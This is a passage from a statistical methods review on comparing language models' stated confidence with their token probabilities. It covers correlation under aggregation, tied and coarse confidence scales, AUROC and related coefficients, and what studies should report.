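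Across individual answers, ρ between internal and expressed confidence ranged from 0.13 to 0.38. Ni and colleagues then sorted the answers by internal confidence, split them into ten equal groups, averaged both signals within each group, and correlated the ten pairs of averages. This raised ρ from 0.22 to 0.95 for ChatGPT on Natural Questions, and from 0.24 to 0.75 for Llama 2.

The model hadn't become any better at expressing its confidence. Suppose that stated confidence follows internal confidence along a straight line, plus random variation that differs from answer to answer. Averaging m answers with similar internal confidence leaves the line where it is but divides the variance of the random part by m. If single answers have a correlation of r, group averages have a correlation of about

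R = r√m / √(1 + (m − 1)r²)

With r = 0.2 and 100 answers per group, R is 0.90. For any r above zero, R moves closer to 1 as questions are added, so it partly measures the size of the test. The formula is for Pearson's coefficient, but ρ between group averages rises for the same reason. In this study, ρ also rises because a scale with only two values limits it on single answers but not on group averages, which are the share of "certain" replies in each group.

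The Parent and Child sets, with 1,513 questions each, allow a rough check of the formula. On Parent, ChatGPT's ρ on single answers was 0.20, from which the formula predicts a little over 0.9 between group averages. Ni and colleagues report 0.88. On Child, ρ on single answers was 0.28, from which the formula predicts about 0.96, but they report 0.48. The Child group averages can't have risen steadily, and with only ten points, a few groups out of order are enough to lower ρ a lot.

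The correlation between group averages shows whether stated confidence and token probability follow a steady trend. The correlation across individual answers is the relevant one for someone reading a single answer, who needs to know how closely its stated confidence reflects its token probability.

### Pooling models and tasks

Zhang and colleagues used even larger groups. They tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, with up to 200 questions from each of the five largest tasks, and on two tasks with free-text answers. For the classification tasks, they calculated the average internal confidence and the average stated confidence for each combination of model, task and prompt, then correlated the two sets of averages, which gave a ρ of 0.47.

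When Zhang and colleagues separated the two types of model, ρ dropped from 0.47 to 0.22 for base models and 0.04 for instruction-tuned ones. The instruction-tuned models tended to have higher values on both signals, so a good part of the original correlation came from the difference between the two types. The association was also weaker between single answers, where Pearson's r averaged 0.135 within each combination. Switching from ρ to r doesn't explain this drop, since r between the setting averages was 0.48.

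Pooling answers from different models can reverse the sign of the correlation. In an invented example, model A's three answers have internal confidences of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 and stated confidences of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. Model B's three answers have internal confidences of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 and stated confidences of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90. Spearman's ρ is −1 within each model but 0.54 across all six answers, because model B is higher on both measures. Pooling easy and hard tasks can have the same effect within a single model.

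Base and instruction-tuned models can rank differently depending on whether the analysis uses setting averages or single answers, so a comparison of averages can mislead about single answers. Across setting averages, base models had the stronger association. Across single answers, the average r was higher for instruction-tuned models (0.172) than for base models (0.118), though the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054).

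It is safer to compute ρ separately for each model, task and prompt, and to publish all the values, or at least their average and range, because the average alone hides much of the variation. For example, when Zhang and colleagues compared versions within each model family, r averaged 0.34 for Qwen2.5 and 0.06 for Llama 3.

For free-text answers, Zhang and colleagues replaced the probability of an option with semantic entropy. They sampled five answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and measured how widely the probability was spread over the groups. Little spread means high confidence. They then compared this measure with the average confidence stated in the five answers. Across the Llama and Mistral models, r ranged from −0.15 to 0.25 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, and from −0.03 to 0.59 on TriviaQA. Both measures describe the question rather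 than any one answer, so these results aren't directly comparable with those for the classification tasks.

The choice of internal signal could matter as much as the choice of prompt. In an additional test with Qwen2.5-14B, the chosen option's probability correlated positively with stated confidence in 15 of 16 combinations of task and prompt. An entropy measure computed from the same option probabilities, with its sign flipped so that higher meant more confident, often correlated negatively. On a task about recognizing paraphrases, the two correlations were 0.58 and −0.36 with the same prompt. However, Zhang and colleagues also measured stated confidence differently for the entropy comparison, asking the model about each option in turn and averaging the confidence it stated, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

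### The spread of the stated scores

The weak association between single answers may partly reflect how little the stated scores vary. If a model states 9 for nearly every question, its scores can't show which answers it assigns a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues looked for predictors of the correlation between stated and internal confidence across 363 combinations of model, task and prompt. The distribution of stated scores was a more consistent predictor than the model's family or version, and the correlation tended to be higher where the scores had a wider spread. With the other variables held constant, one standard deviation more spread went with a correlation 0.19 standard deviations higher.

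The same increase in spread went with a 0.78 standard deviation increase in the distance between internal and expressed confidence. So the settings that did better on association did worse on agreement in value, and the loss in agreement was larger than the gain in association. Expressed scores in a narrow, high band are close to internal confidence when it is also high, as it often is in instruction-tuned models, whereas scores that use the whole scale can differ from it more.

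These tendencies across many settings don't show that making a model vary its scores would improve anything, since adding random numbers to the scores would also widen their spread. There are also exceptions. The stated scores of the 14-billion-parameter base model had a standard deviation of 1.23 in Qwen2.5 and 0.71 in Qwen3. The Qwen3 models as a group had a lower correlation than the Qwen2.5 models, as the general pattern would suggest, but they also had a greater distance between the signals.

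Zhang and colleagues turn their findings into advice for people who want to use stated confidence:

- If nearly all scores are 9 or 10, don't use them for fine distinctions.
- If the scores are well spread and, on test questions, rise with correctness or internal confidence, use them to rank or weight answers, but don't read them as probabilities.
- If a change of tone in the prompt raises the scores without improving the association, treat the rise as inflation.
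- If token probabilities are available and stated confidence is far above them, flag the answer, abstain, or sample more answers.

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the second point with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, which answered each classification question 16 times. The most frequent answer was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by the model's choice among three confidence phrases raised accuracy to 75.3%, and weighting by a confidence score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%. This is only one model, but the result suggests that stated confidence can be useful even when its correlation with token probabilities is low or unknown.

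### Signals that disagree can both be useful

Marashian and colleagues found an extreme case of low correlation in machine translation. They used translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian by two open models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B. Human annotators had marked the errors, so every token counted as right or wrong. The researchers asked each model to state its confidence by listing the parts it doubted, or by rating every word or token with a number or a phrase.

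Across both models, all five languages and all five ways of asking, ρ between stated confidence and token probability ranged from −0.14 to 0.18. Replacing token probability with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities made almost no difference. If ρ were taken as a test of quality, these results would imply that at least one of the signals was uninformative.

Token probability and the confidence number the model gave for each word did about equally well at finding errors. Marashian and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. For Aya 23, token probability scored 0.12 and the stated numbers scored 0.13, against 0.04 for random guessing. For Llama 3 70B, the scores were 0.12 and 0.16, against 0.06. These scores are too low for either signal to be good at proofreading. Both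 signals still carried some information about errors, although neither was much use for predicting the other.

Two confidence signals can be uncorrelated and still both be informative. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, each signal is either high or low, and each of the four combinations occurs 25 times. All 25 answers are right when both signals are high, 15 are right in each combination where only one is high, and 5 are right when both are low. The correlation between the signals is zero, but for each signal, 80% of answers are right when it is high and 40% when it is low. Using both signals separates the answers better than using one, with accuracy ranging from 20% to 100%. When each signal is informative by itself, a low ρ between them can be an advantage, because a second signal that repeated the first would add nothing.

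We should expect a low correlation between two weak signals of correctness, although real signals are seldom completely independent. If they are related only because both tend to be higher on right answers, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with correctness. In the study by Ni and colleagues, GPT-Instruct (an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series) had the lowest ρ between its signals, 0.13, on the Parent questions. On these questions, its internal confidence had a ρ of 0.44 with correctness, and its stated confidence had a ρ of 0.26. The product is 0.11, so nearly all of the small association between the signals could come from each being somewhat informative.

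Evidence from inside the models also suggests that token probabilities and stated confidence are different signals. The activity at the last token before an answer determines the probabilities for the answer's first token. If stated confidence were a report of those probabilities, interfering with that activity should change the stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that this position plays no causal part in stated confidence. A simple linear model could predict stated confidence much better from the activity just after the answer (R² of about 0.75) than from the activity just before it (about 0.2). The study interprets these results to mean that the model separately assesses how well the answer fits the question.

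High correlations also need caution, because two signals from one model can easily share a mistake, which will appear as agreement in ρ. In Ruin Names, one of the tasks used by Zhang and colleagues, models choose which of four altered names of artists or films is a funny edit. Models did rather badly on it, but their stated and internal confidence were comparatively strongly correlated. Zhang and colleagues suspect that both signals followed how familiar a name looked, which has little to do with whether the joke works.

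### Models that reason before answering

Most of the results so far come from models that answered immediately. Many current models first write a long chain of reasoning, which changes what the probability of the answer means. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be C", the next letter will be C with a probability close to 1, even if the model switched between B and C for several pages. The problem of earlier text influencing the answer's probability is most severe here because the model writes that text itself.

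*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) states that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over the whole reasoning chain, that a single answer token captures only a small part of it, and that researchers haven't agreed on a replacement measure. A ρ near zero between that token's probability and stated confidence may therefore reflect a poor choice of internal signal more than how the model expresses confidence.

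One alternative is to use the whole chain, for example by averaging the log-probabilities of all its tokens or of its least confident passages. Another is to have the model answer the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) notes that measures such as semantic entropy describe uncertainty across sampled answers, not within one chain. The two can differ greatly. If 12 of 20 chains end in C and 8 end in B, the model gives C about 60% of the time, but the final letter may have a probability of 0.99 in every chain.

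In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) built a different internal signal from the first word of each paragraph in the reasoning of four open models. Words such as "Therefore" were more probable in chains that led to right answers, and words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" in chains that led to wrong ones. For each chain, they subtracted the total probability of the words linked to wrong answers from that of the words linked to right answers. The ρ between this difference and the confidence the model stated at the end was 0.83 in one model, 0.90 in another and exactly 1 in the other two.

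Those values look too high for single answers and probably don't describe them. With few items and no ties, ρ can take only certain values. A ρ of 0.8286 is possible with six items and 0.9 with five, and the significance levels that Hwang and colleagues report fit those sample sizes. They most likely averaged the chains within each confidence phrase and correlated the five or six averages. Their results would then be comparable to the group averages of Ni and colleagues, not to GPT-4's 0.42. They also compared their signal with the average log-probability of each chain and found r between 0.53 and 0.72, but both of those signals are internal.

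The timing of the confidence question also matters more for these models. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before the model starts to reason is an estimate of how likely it is to solve the problem at all, while confidence stated after it has answered is an estimate of how likely that particular answer is to be right. Only the later estimate should be compared with a signal or a grade from the same reasoning chain.

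Researchers can make all of these comparisons with an open model, but closed models may limit them. Companies that run closed models may return token probabilities for the answer, for the answer and its main alternatives, or not at all, and they may hide the reasoning. Kumar and colleagues had to leave out Google's PaLM 2 because they couldn't get its token probabilities. Hwang and colleagues say their method is hard to apply to closed models such as GPT and Gemini because it needs both the probabilities and the full chain of reasoning. A study of a closed model should record the test date, what the interface returned, and for which tokens.

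When token probabilities are hidden, repeated sampling can still estimate a model's internal confidence. The share of samples that end in a given answer estimates the probability that the model gives that answer, averaged over all the reasoning it might write. One of the studies in Kim and Kang's review used ten samples per question because token probabilities weren't available. The estimate is coarse, since ten samples allow only eleven different values, and each extra sample requires another full chain of reasoning. It also measures how consistent a model is, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

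## Tied values and coarse confidence scales

Models often state the same confidence for many answers, whereas token probabilities rarely tie. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports a test of the open model Qwen3-32B on 872 movie reviews from the SST-2 test set. The model labeled each review as positive or negative and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. It used only eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its scores were exactly 95, which leaves no way to rank those answers by stated confidence.

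### How few values models use

Other models and tasks show the same pattern. Merdjanovska and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and added three larger datasets, in which the models graded reviews on five levels, sorted questions by topic, or judged whether a product matched a search (the ESCI dataset). Averaged over the four datasets, the five most common scores made up 92% of answers for Qwen3-32B and 96% for Claude. When the models reasoned before answering, the figures were still 89% and 90%.

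In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models 3,136 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. All six could give any whole number from 0 to 100 as their confidence.

| Model | Commonest score | Share of answers with it | Share with the three commonest | Distinct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 |
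| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 |

High accuracy doesn't explain the clustering. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the answers it gave a confidence of 100, and GPT-5.2 on 85% of those it gave 95. Dai and Wang conclude that the most common score works as a default output. The models can still rank answers fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88.

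Ties can be much more common in small models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 87% to 97% of answers had confidence at the top of the scale. The AUROCs were between 0.527 and 0.683, and the little ranking there was came almost entirely from the remaining 3% to 13% of answers.

### Where the shortcut formula breaks down

The shortcut formula for Spearman's ρ, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), fails most clearly when a model states the same confidence every time. In that case ρ is undefined, but the formula still gives a number. With ten answers, each confidence value gets the midrank 5.5. If the token probabilities have no ties, their ranks run from 1 to 10, so Σd² is 82.5 and the formula gives 1 − 495/990 = 0.5. The result is the same for any number of answers, because Σd² is then always n(n² − 1)/12. A researcher could therefore report a moderate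 correlation for a signal that never changes.

Nearly constant signals also cause problems. Suppose a model states 0.95 for nine answers and 0.90 for one. The low answer gets rank 1 and the others share the midrank 6. The table shows the results of both formulas for three positions of the low answer among the token probabilities.

| Token-probability rank of the answer stated at 0.90 | ρ from midranks | Shortcut formula |
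|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| 10 (highest) | −0.52 | 0.09 |

In the middle row, Σd² is 100, so the shortcut gives 1 − 600/990, or 0.39. Applying Pearson's formula to the midranks gives a numerator of 2.5 and sums of squares of 82.5 and 22.5, so ρ is 0.06. The shortcut does worse in the bottom row, where it gives a positive value even though the only answer the model doubted had the highest token probability.

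### The highest ρ a coarse signal can reach

Even the correctly calculated ρ for the top row is only 0.52, although the model gave its lowest confidence to the answer that most deserved it. This is the highest value possible with nine answers at one confidence level and one at another.

The limit follows from S = n(n² − 1)/12, the sum of the squared deviations of n untied ranks. A group of t tied answers would otherwise have taken t consecutive ranks, whose squared deviations from their own average add up to t(t² − 1)/12. Giving them all the midrank removes exactly that amount, so the coarse list has the total

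S_c = S − Σt(t² − 1)/12

where the sum runs over the groups of tied answers. Now suppose the coarse signal follows the continuous one perfectly, so that an answer with a higher stated confidence always has a higher token probability as well. The continuous ranks in each group then average out to the group's midrank. The sum of the products of the deviations, the numerator of ρ, is therefore also S_c, and

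ρ = S_c / √(S × S_c) = √(S_c / S)

With many answers, this is very nearly

highest possible ρ = √(1 − Σf³)

where f is the share of answers at each level. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give √(1 − 0.729 − 0.001), or 0.52. Shares of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 give 0.80.

The cubes make the biggest group count for most. Two levels used equally often allow a ρ of 0.87, and five allow 0.98, so a short scale does little harm if a model really uses all of it. A single value that holds half of the answers limits ρ to 0.94 at most, one that holds 70% to 0.81, and one that holds 90% to 0.52. In Dai and Wang's data, the limit for GPT-5.2 could be as high as 0.95, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's can't exceed 0.82. For small models with 87% to 97% of answers at the top, even perfect agreement with token probability would give a ρ of only 0.58 down to 0.30. (Right-or-wrong labels are also a coarse list, so a similar limit applies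 to them.)

The limit affects how a moderate correlation should be read. Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-4 mostly chose the two most confident phrases in their experiment. If, hypothetically, it had picked "very certain" 80% of the time and "fairly certain" 20%, ρ could not have exceeded 0.69, and the observed 0.42 on common-sense questions would be about 60% of the maximum. A paper should report the actual shares so that readers can calculate this limit.

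Dividing ρ by its limit shows roughly how much of the shortfall comes from coarseness and how much from answers in the wrong order. The adjusted figure shouldn't replace ρ, because someone who sees "very certain" on four answers out of five has no finer ranking to use.

The same sum, Σf³, also measures the error of the shortcut. When only the stated confidence has ties and there are many answers, the shortcut gives about

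c × ρ + Σf³/2

where c is the highest possible ρ. If the two signals are unrelated, the first term is zero and the shortcut gives Σf³/2, which is larger the more the scores bunch together. So it rewards models for being coarse.

The shortcut formula may affect the results of Kumar and colleagues, whose paper prints it next to a six-level scale, but this doesn't show how they computed their values. Their results weakly suggest that they did it correctly, because the oldest model they tested had values between −0.04 and 0.01. If that model had spread its answers 60%, 30% and 10% over three phrases, the shortcut would have given 0.12 for unrelated signals. It would have given a value near zero only if the model had used all six phrases about equally often, or if the true correlation had been slightly negative.

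### How other coefficients treat ties

Psychologists have long argued about ties, because people also use confidence scales coarsely. Their preferred measure of discrimination is Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the sum of the two. Gamma excludes tied pairs.

Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, show the consequences with a hypothetical example. A participant studies 50 word pairs, rates from 0 to 100 how likely she is to remember each one, and later remembers 30. Her ratings correspond to a model's stated confidence.

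| Prediction | 0–9 | 10–19 | 20–29 | 30–39 | 40–49 | 50–59 | 60–69 | 70–79 | 80–89 | 90–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Forgotten | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, but in 625 of them both items were remembered or both were forgotten. Only the other 600 pairs can show whether the predictions separate remembered items from forgotten ones. Higham and Higham then merge neighboring bins, first into five and then into two (below 50, and 50 or above), and compute gamma each time. The other coefficients below come from the same counts.

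| | Ten bins | Five bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant pairs | 554 | 540 | 425 |
| Discordant pairs | 28 | 24 | 15 |
| Pairs tied in prediction only | 18 | 36 | 160 |
| Gamma | 0.904 | 0.915 | 0.932 |
| AUROC | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.842 |
| Somers' D | 0.877 | 0.860 | 0.683 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.751 | 0.749 | 0.674 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.648 | 0.674 | 0.674 |

The participant's memory and judgment are the same in every column, but gamma rises as merging bins discards information, because merging turns a larger share of the discordant pairs into ties. Going from ten bins to two ties 23% of the concordant pairs and 46% of the discordant ones. Discordant pairs are more likely to become ties because their confidence ratings tend to be closer together. In this example, a forgotten item is never more than four bins above a remembered one, while a concordant pair can be nine bins apart.

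AUROC falls because it counts each tie as one half, which is the average result of ordering the tied answers at random. A new tie lowers the score by half a point if the pair was concordant and raises it by half a point if the pair was discordant, and far more of the new ties come from concordant pairs.

Somers' D has the same numerator as gamma, but divides by all 600 pairs that differ in outcome, including those tied in prediction. At ten bins, it is (554 − 28)/600, or 0.877. It is the same measure as AUROC on a scale from −1 to 1:

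Somers' D = 2 × AUROC − 1

The coefficient isn't symmetric. Dividing instead by the pairs that differ in prediction measures something different, so a paper has to specify which version it used.

Spearman's ρ falls less than Somers' D. Going from ten bins to two shrinks its numerator by 22%, in proportion to the number of concordant minus discordant pairs, but also shrinks its denominator by 13%, because midranks vary less when the bins are wide.

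Tau-b rises when the scale is reduced from ten bins to five. Its denominator depends on the number of pairs with different predictions, including pairs with the same outcome, such as two remembered items. A finer scale separates more of these same-outcome pairs, which increases the denominator but adds nothing to the numerator. Counting pairs of any kind, ten bins separate 1,098 and two bins separate 616. With ten bins filled like these, tau-b could not exceed 0.74 even if every remembered item had a higher prediction than every forgotten one, so it is an awkward measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

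Higham and Higham propose calculating gamma as 2 × AUROC − 1, which makes it the same as Somers' D. They compared this version and the usual formula with the value that the underlying evidence would give without rounding, using 36 simulated settings with 100,000 participants in each and scales of 6, 10 or 101 points. The usual formula tended to come out too high and the AUROC version too low, but the AUROC version was closer in 31 of the 36 settings. When the evidence for right answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones, the AUROC version did worse than the usual formula only in settings where participants gave high ratings freely, as language models do.

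A low estimate is less of a problem for models than it was for psychologists. Higham and Higham want to know how well a person can tell right from wrong, whatever the rating scale. Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot has only the number it gives, so rounding removes information they could have used. AUROC with ties counted as one half is therefore the better choice here, and gamma should be reported with the number of pairs it leaves out.

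Splitting confidence into "high" and "low" makes the treatment of ties even more important. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) describes a test of whether models' confidence scores are usable. An earlier version of the test split each model's scores at the median, and 31 of 33 models passed. Counting scores equal to the median as low instead of high made 28 of the 33 fail. The study now uses fixed cut points and recommends testing at the threshold the finished system will use.

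### Straight lines and steps in accuracy–rejection curves

The same difficulty affects the accuracy–rejection curve, a popular way to judge how useful a confidence signal is in practice. The curve shows how accurate a model's remaining answers are after a system rejects the least confident 10%, 20% and so on. The area under the curve (AUARC) summarizes it in one number.

A coarse signal gives only a few points on this curve. On SST-2, rejecting the 205 least confident answers from Qwen3-32B (23.6%) left an accuracy of 97.9%. The next 140 answers all had the same score, so the next possible threshold rejected 345 (39.7%) and left an accuracy of 98.7%. Reaching at least 98% accuracy therefore meant rejecting another 16% of the answers for a gain of less than one percentage point.

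To compute the area, software has to fill in the gaps between real points. It can draw a straight line from one point to the next, or hold accuracy constant until the next threshold and then jump. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared the two approaches for five confidence signals from Qwen3-32B, averaging over their four test sets.

| Confidence signal | AUARC with straight lines | AUARC with steps | Share of the five commonest values |
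|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| One stated number | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Stated number for the better of two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
| Average of four stated numbers | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |

Agreement among four samples drops from first place to last. It can take at most four values, so most of its curve is interpolated between points. Token probability doesn't change because its points are close together.

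Much of the inflation probably comes from the right-hand end of the curve. By convention, accuracy is 100% once the system has rejected everything, so a straight line from the last real threshold to that point rises to 100% however uninformative the signal is. Random confidence scores had an AUARC of 0.652 in this study, which is roughly the model's average accuracy. At the same accuracy, a constant confidence score would get 0.65 with steps but 0.83 with straight lines, higher than any of the five real signals.

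Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend drawing the curve in steps for this reason. Straight lines between two real thresholds are defensible if the system is allowed to reject tied answers at random, since its accuracy would then change gradually. But random rejection can't produce the final climb to 100%. Merdjanovska and colleagues also found that the LM-Polygraph package adds a point to the curve after every answer, even when many share a score, so the result depends on how it orders the ties.

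The advice to use steps doesn't apply to AUROC. The paper describes steps as the default there too, but counting ties as one half is equivalent to joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines, as Higham and Higham do in their formula. Straight lines do no harm here because the ROC curve of a constant signal is a diagonal with an area of 0.5, which is the correct score for an uninformative signal.

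### Getting finer scores from the same digits

When a model writes "95", it has also assigned probabilities to the digits it didn't write. Merdjanovska and colleagues use them to recover some of the lost resolution. Their score is the expected value of the tens digit, times ten, plus the expected value of the units digit:

score = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Suppose a model writes a confidence of 95, with probabilities of 0.8 for 9 and 0.2 for 8 as the tens digit, and 0.7 for 5 and 0.3 for 0 as the units digit. The score is then 88 + 3.5, or 91.5, instead of 95. The probabilities of the units digit depend on the tens digit before it, but the usual interfaces return them only for the tens digit the model wrote. The method treats the two digits as independent, which matters little because the tens digit affects the score much more.

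On SST-2, the number of distinct scores rose from 8 to 630, and the share of answers a system had to reject to reach 98% accuracy fell from 39.7% to 28.1%. Over the four test sets, AUARC with steps rose from 0.713 to 0.736. This is slightly above the 0.734 from averaging four stated numbers, which takes about four times as much compute. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, below the 0.689 for the better of two guesses. Calibration error hardly changed. The main gain is a wider choice of thresholds, with a small improvement in the ranking.

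Merdjanovska and colleagues also report Spearman's ρ between the original and weighted scores. It was 0.93 on SST-2, 0.97 on the five-grade reviews, 0.90 on topics and 0.76 on ESCI. They reason that a correlation above 0.98 would make the new score redundant, and take the average of 0.89 as evidence of a clear difference. But the ceiling formula suggests that ρ could hardly have exceeded 0.93 on SST-2, even if the weighting had only ordered tied answers and never reversed a pair, because more than half of the original scores were 95 and another 16% shared a single other value. The two scores therefore agree there about as well as eight values allow. The 0.76 on ESCI may reflect real reversals or just heavier clustering, and telling which would require the share of original scores at each level.

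The weighted score is computed from token probabilities, so comparing it with internal confidence no longer tests only what the model tells the user. A study of whether users can rely on stated confidence should compute the correlation from the original numbers, including ties. The weighted score is useful to a developer who can access the probabilities and wants a better filter.

### Does a different scale help?

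Researchers who don't have token probabilities can still change the confidence scale they give the model. Dai and Wang tried scales ranging from 0–5 to 0–100, scales with a raised lower end such as 60–100, and odd ranges such as 0–73 and 3–38. They always told the model that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest meant absolute certainty.

They judged each scale mainly by meta-d′, a measure from signal detection theory. A cut point divides the confidence scores into high and low, and meta-d′ compares how often right and wrong answers get high confidence. They divide meta-d′ by d′, which is meant to capture performance on the task itself, and call the ratio metacognitive efficiency.

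All seven models (the original six and Llama 3 8B) had their best ratio on the 0–20 scale. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 on the 0–100 scale to 0.95, and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. Both gains stayed the same when Dai and Wang made the models' outputs more random. The 0–5 scale gave the lowest meta-d′ for every model. Raising the lower end of the scale to 60 reduced every model's ratio, to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and 0.43 for Qwen3-30B, because the models kept giving ratings near the top instead of spreading them over the new range.

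Models still tended to give round numbers when the scale had an unusual range. Only 7 of the 36 whole numbers from 3 to 38 are multiples of five, yet they made up between 58% and 68% of the scores. As many as 21% of replies fell clearly outside the range. The tendency toward round numbers also helps explain why the 0–100 scale offers so little extra resolution. About 90% or more of the scores on it were multiples of five, so models used it much like the 0–20 scale, which has 21 steps.

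The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Dai and Wang rescale every score to a range from 0 to 1, then split the scores into high and low confidence at 0.90 or 0.95. A stated 95 becomes 0.95 on the 0–100 scale but 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, so at the 0.90 cutoff, a model that writes 95 on both scales moves from high to low confidence even if it ranks its answers the same way. On the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, only the top score counts as high at either cutoff. Some of the differences between scales may therefore come from where the cutoff falls. Their definition of d′ also uses confidence scores, which makes the ratio hard to interpret as a comparison with task performance. Computing AUROC on the original scores would avoid both problems.

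Merdjanovska and colleagues found much smaller effects when they replaced a 0–100 scale with 0–9. For confidence stated by Qwen3-32B, the AUARC with steps was 0.713 on the 0–100 scale and 0.716 on the 0–9 scale. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 0.771 and 0.773. A scale of about ten or twenty values seems to lose little compared with 0–100, and might gain something. These results are a reason to try several scales on a small sample, but they don't suggest that a new scale will fix a poor signal.

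Changing the confidence scale can also affect a model's answers. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, models that got 59% to 76% of questions right when stating their confidence as a number fell to between 0.2% and 4.2% with one particular prompt that offered ten categories. One model still got 65.2% right, so categories alone don't explain the drop. Any comparison of scales needs the accuracy on each scale as well as the confidence scores.

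### Constant signals and what to report

Readers can learn most of what they need to know about ties from the number of distinct values the signal took and the share of answers that had the most common value. The share matters more, since a model can use 17 values and still give the same one to two-thirds of its answers. If readers have the share of answers at each value, they can work out the ceiling on the correlation. Both numbers are best reported separately for each model and task, because pooling models can make each look more varied than it is.

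If a signal is constant, ρ should be reported as undefined. The Python library SciPy returns "nan" (not a number) with a warning. Averaging ρ over models can then be misleading. Suppose seven of ten models have an average ρ of 0.40 and the other three always state a confidence of 100. Many averaging functions skip the missing values and return 0.40, which hides the three worst signals. Replacing the missing values with zeros gives 0.28, which treats signals that never vary like signals that vary without any relation to token probability. It is clearer to write that ρ averaged 0.40 in seven models and was undefined in three. AUROC avoids this problem because it is defined for a constant signal as long as there are both right and wrong answers.

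Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, handled a case like this well. They tested whether 13 models that can read text and images were less certain where people disagreed. Each model judged whether a text or picture supported a statement, contradicted it or left it open. One measure of a model's uncertainty was the number of labels, from one to three, that it could not rule out at a chosen error rate. They correlated this number with two measures of human uncertainty, which should have given 26 values of ρ for the text task.

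One model, Molmo2-8B, always had exactly one label left on the text task. Riedler and colleagues marked its two correlations "n/a" and reported that 17 of the remaining 24 (71%) were statistically significant. Counting the two as zeros would have given 17 of 26 (65%). The entropy of the model's label probabilities did vary from item to item, so the two correlations were missing because of the measure, not because the model lacked uncertainty.

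They had rejected another way of building the label sets because it left all three labels in every set on the picture task, which would have made ρ undefined for every model. The method they chose still left some signals nearly constant. InternVL3.5-4B averaged 1.098 labels per set on the text task, so at least 90% of its sets must have held a single label. Its ρ against a measure without ties could not have exceeded about 0.52 with so many tied values.

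## Correlating confidence with right and wrong answers

With right-or-wrong grades, the size of Spearman's ρ depends on both how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how many answers are right. AUROC measures only the separation, and a short formula relates it to ρ.

### From mean ranks to AUROC

Suppose we rank n answers by confidence, with 1 for the lowest and no ties, and that n₁ of them are right and n₀ wrong. An answer's rank is one more than the number of answers below it. For a right answer, the right answers below it number (n₁ − 1)/2 on average, and the wrong answers below it number AUROC × n₀ on average, since AUROC is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer is higher. The mean ranks of the right and wrong answers are therefore

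M₁ = 1 + (n₁ − 1)/2 + AUROC × n₀

M₀ = 1 + (n₀ − 1)/2 + (1 − AUROC) × n₁

and subtracting one from the other leaves

M₁ − M₀ = n(AUROC − ½)

When one of two lists has only two values, Pearson's r equals the difference between the group means, times √(p(1 − p)), divided by the standard deviation of the other list. Here p is accuracy, the share of right answers. The ranks from 1 to n have a standard deviation of √((n² − 1)/12), so for all but very small samples

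ρ ≈ 2√(3p(1 − p)) × (AUROC − ½)

The five invented answers from the start have an accuracy of 60%, an AUROC of 5/6, and a ρ of 0.58. The approximation gives a ρ of 0.57.

| Accuracy | ρ at AUROC 1 | ρ at AUROC 0.90 | ρ at AUROC 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 99% | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

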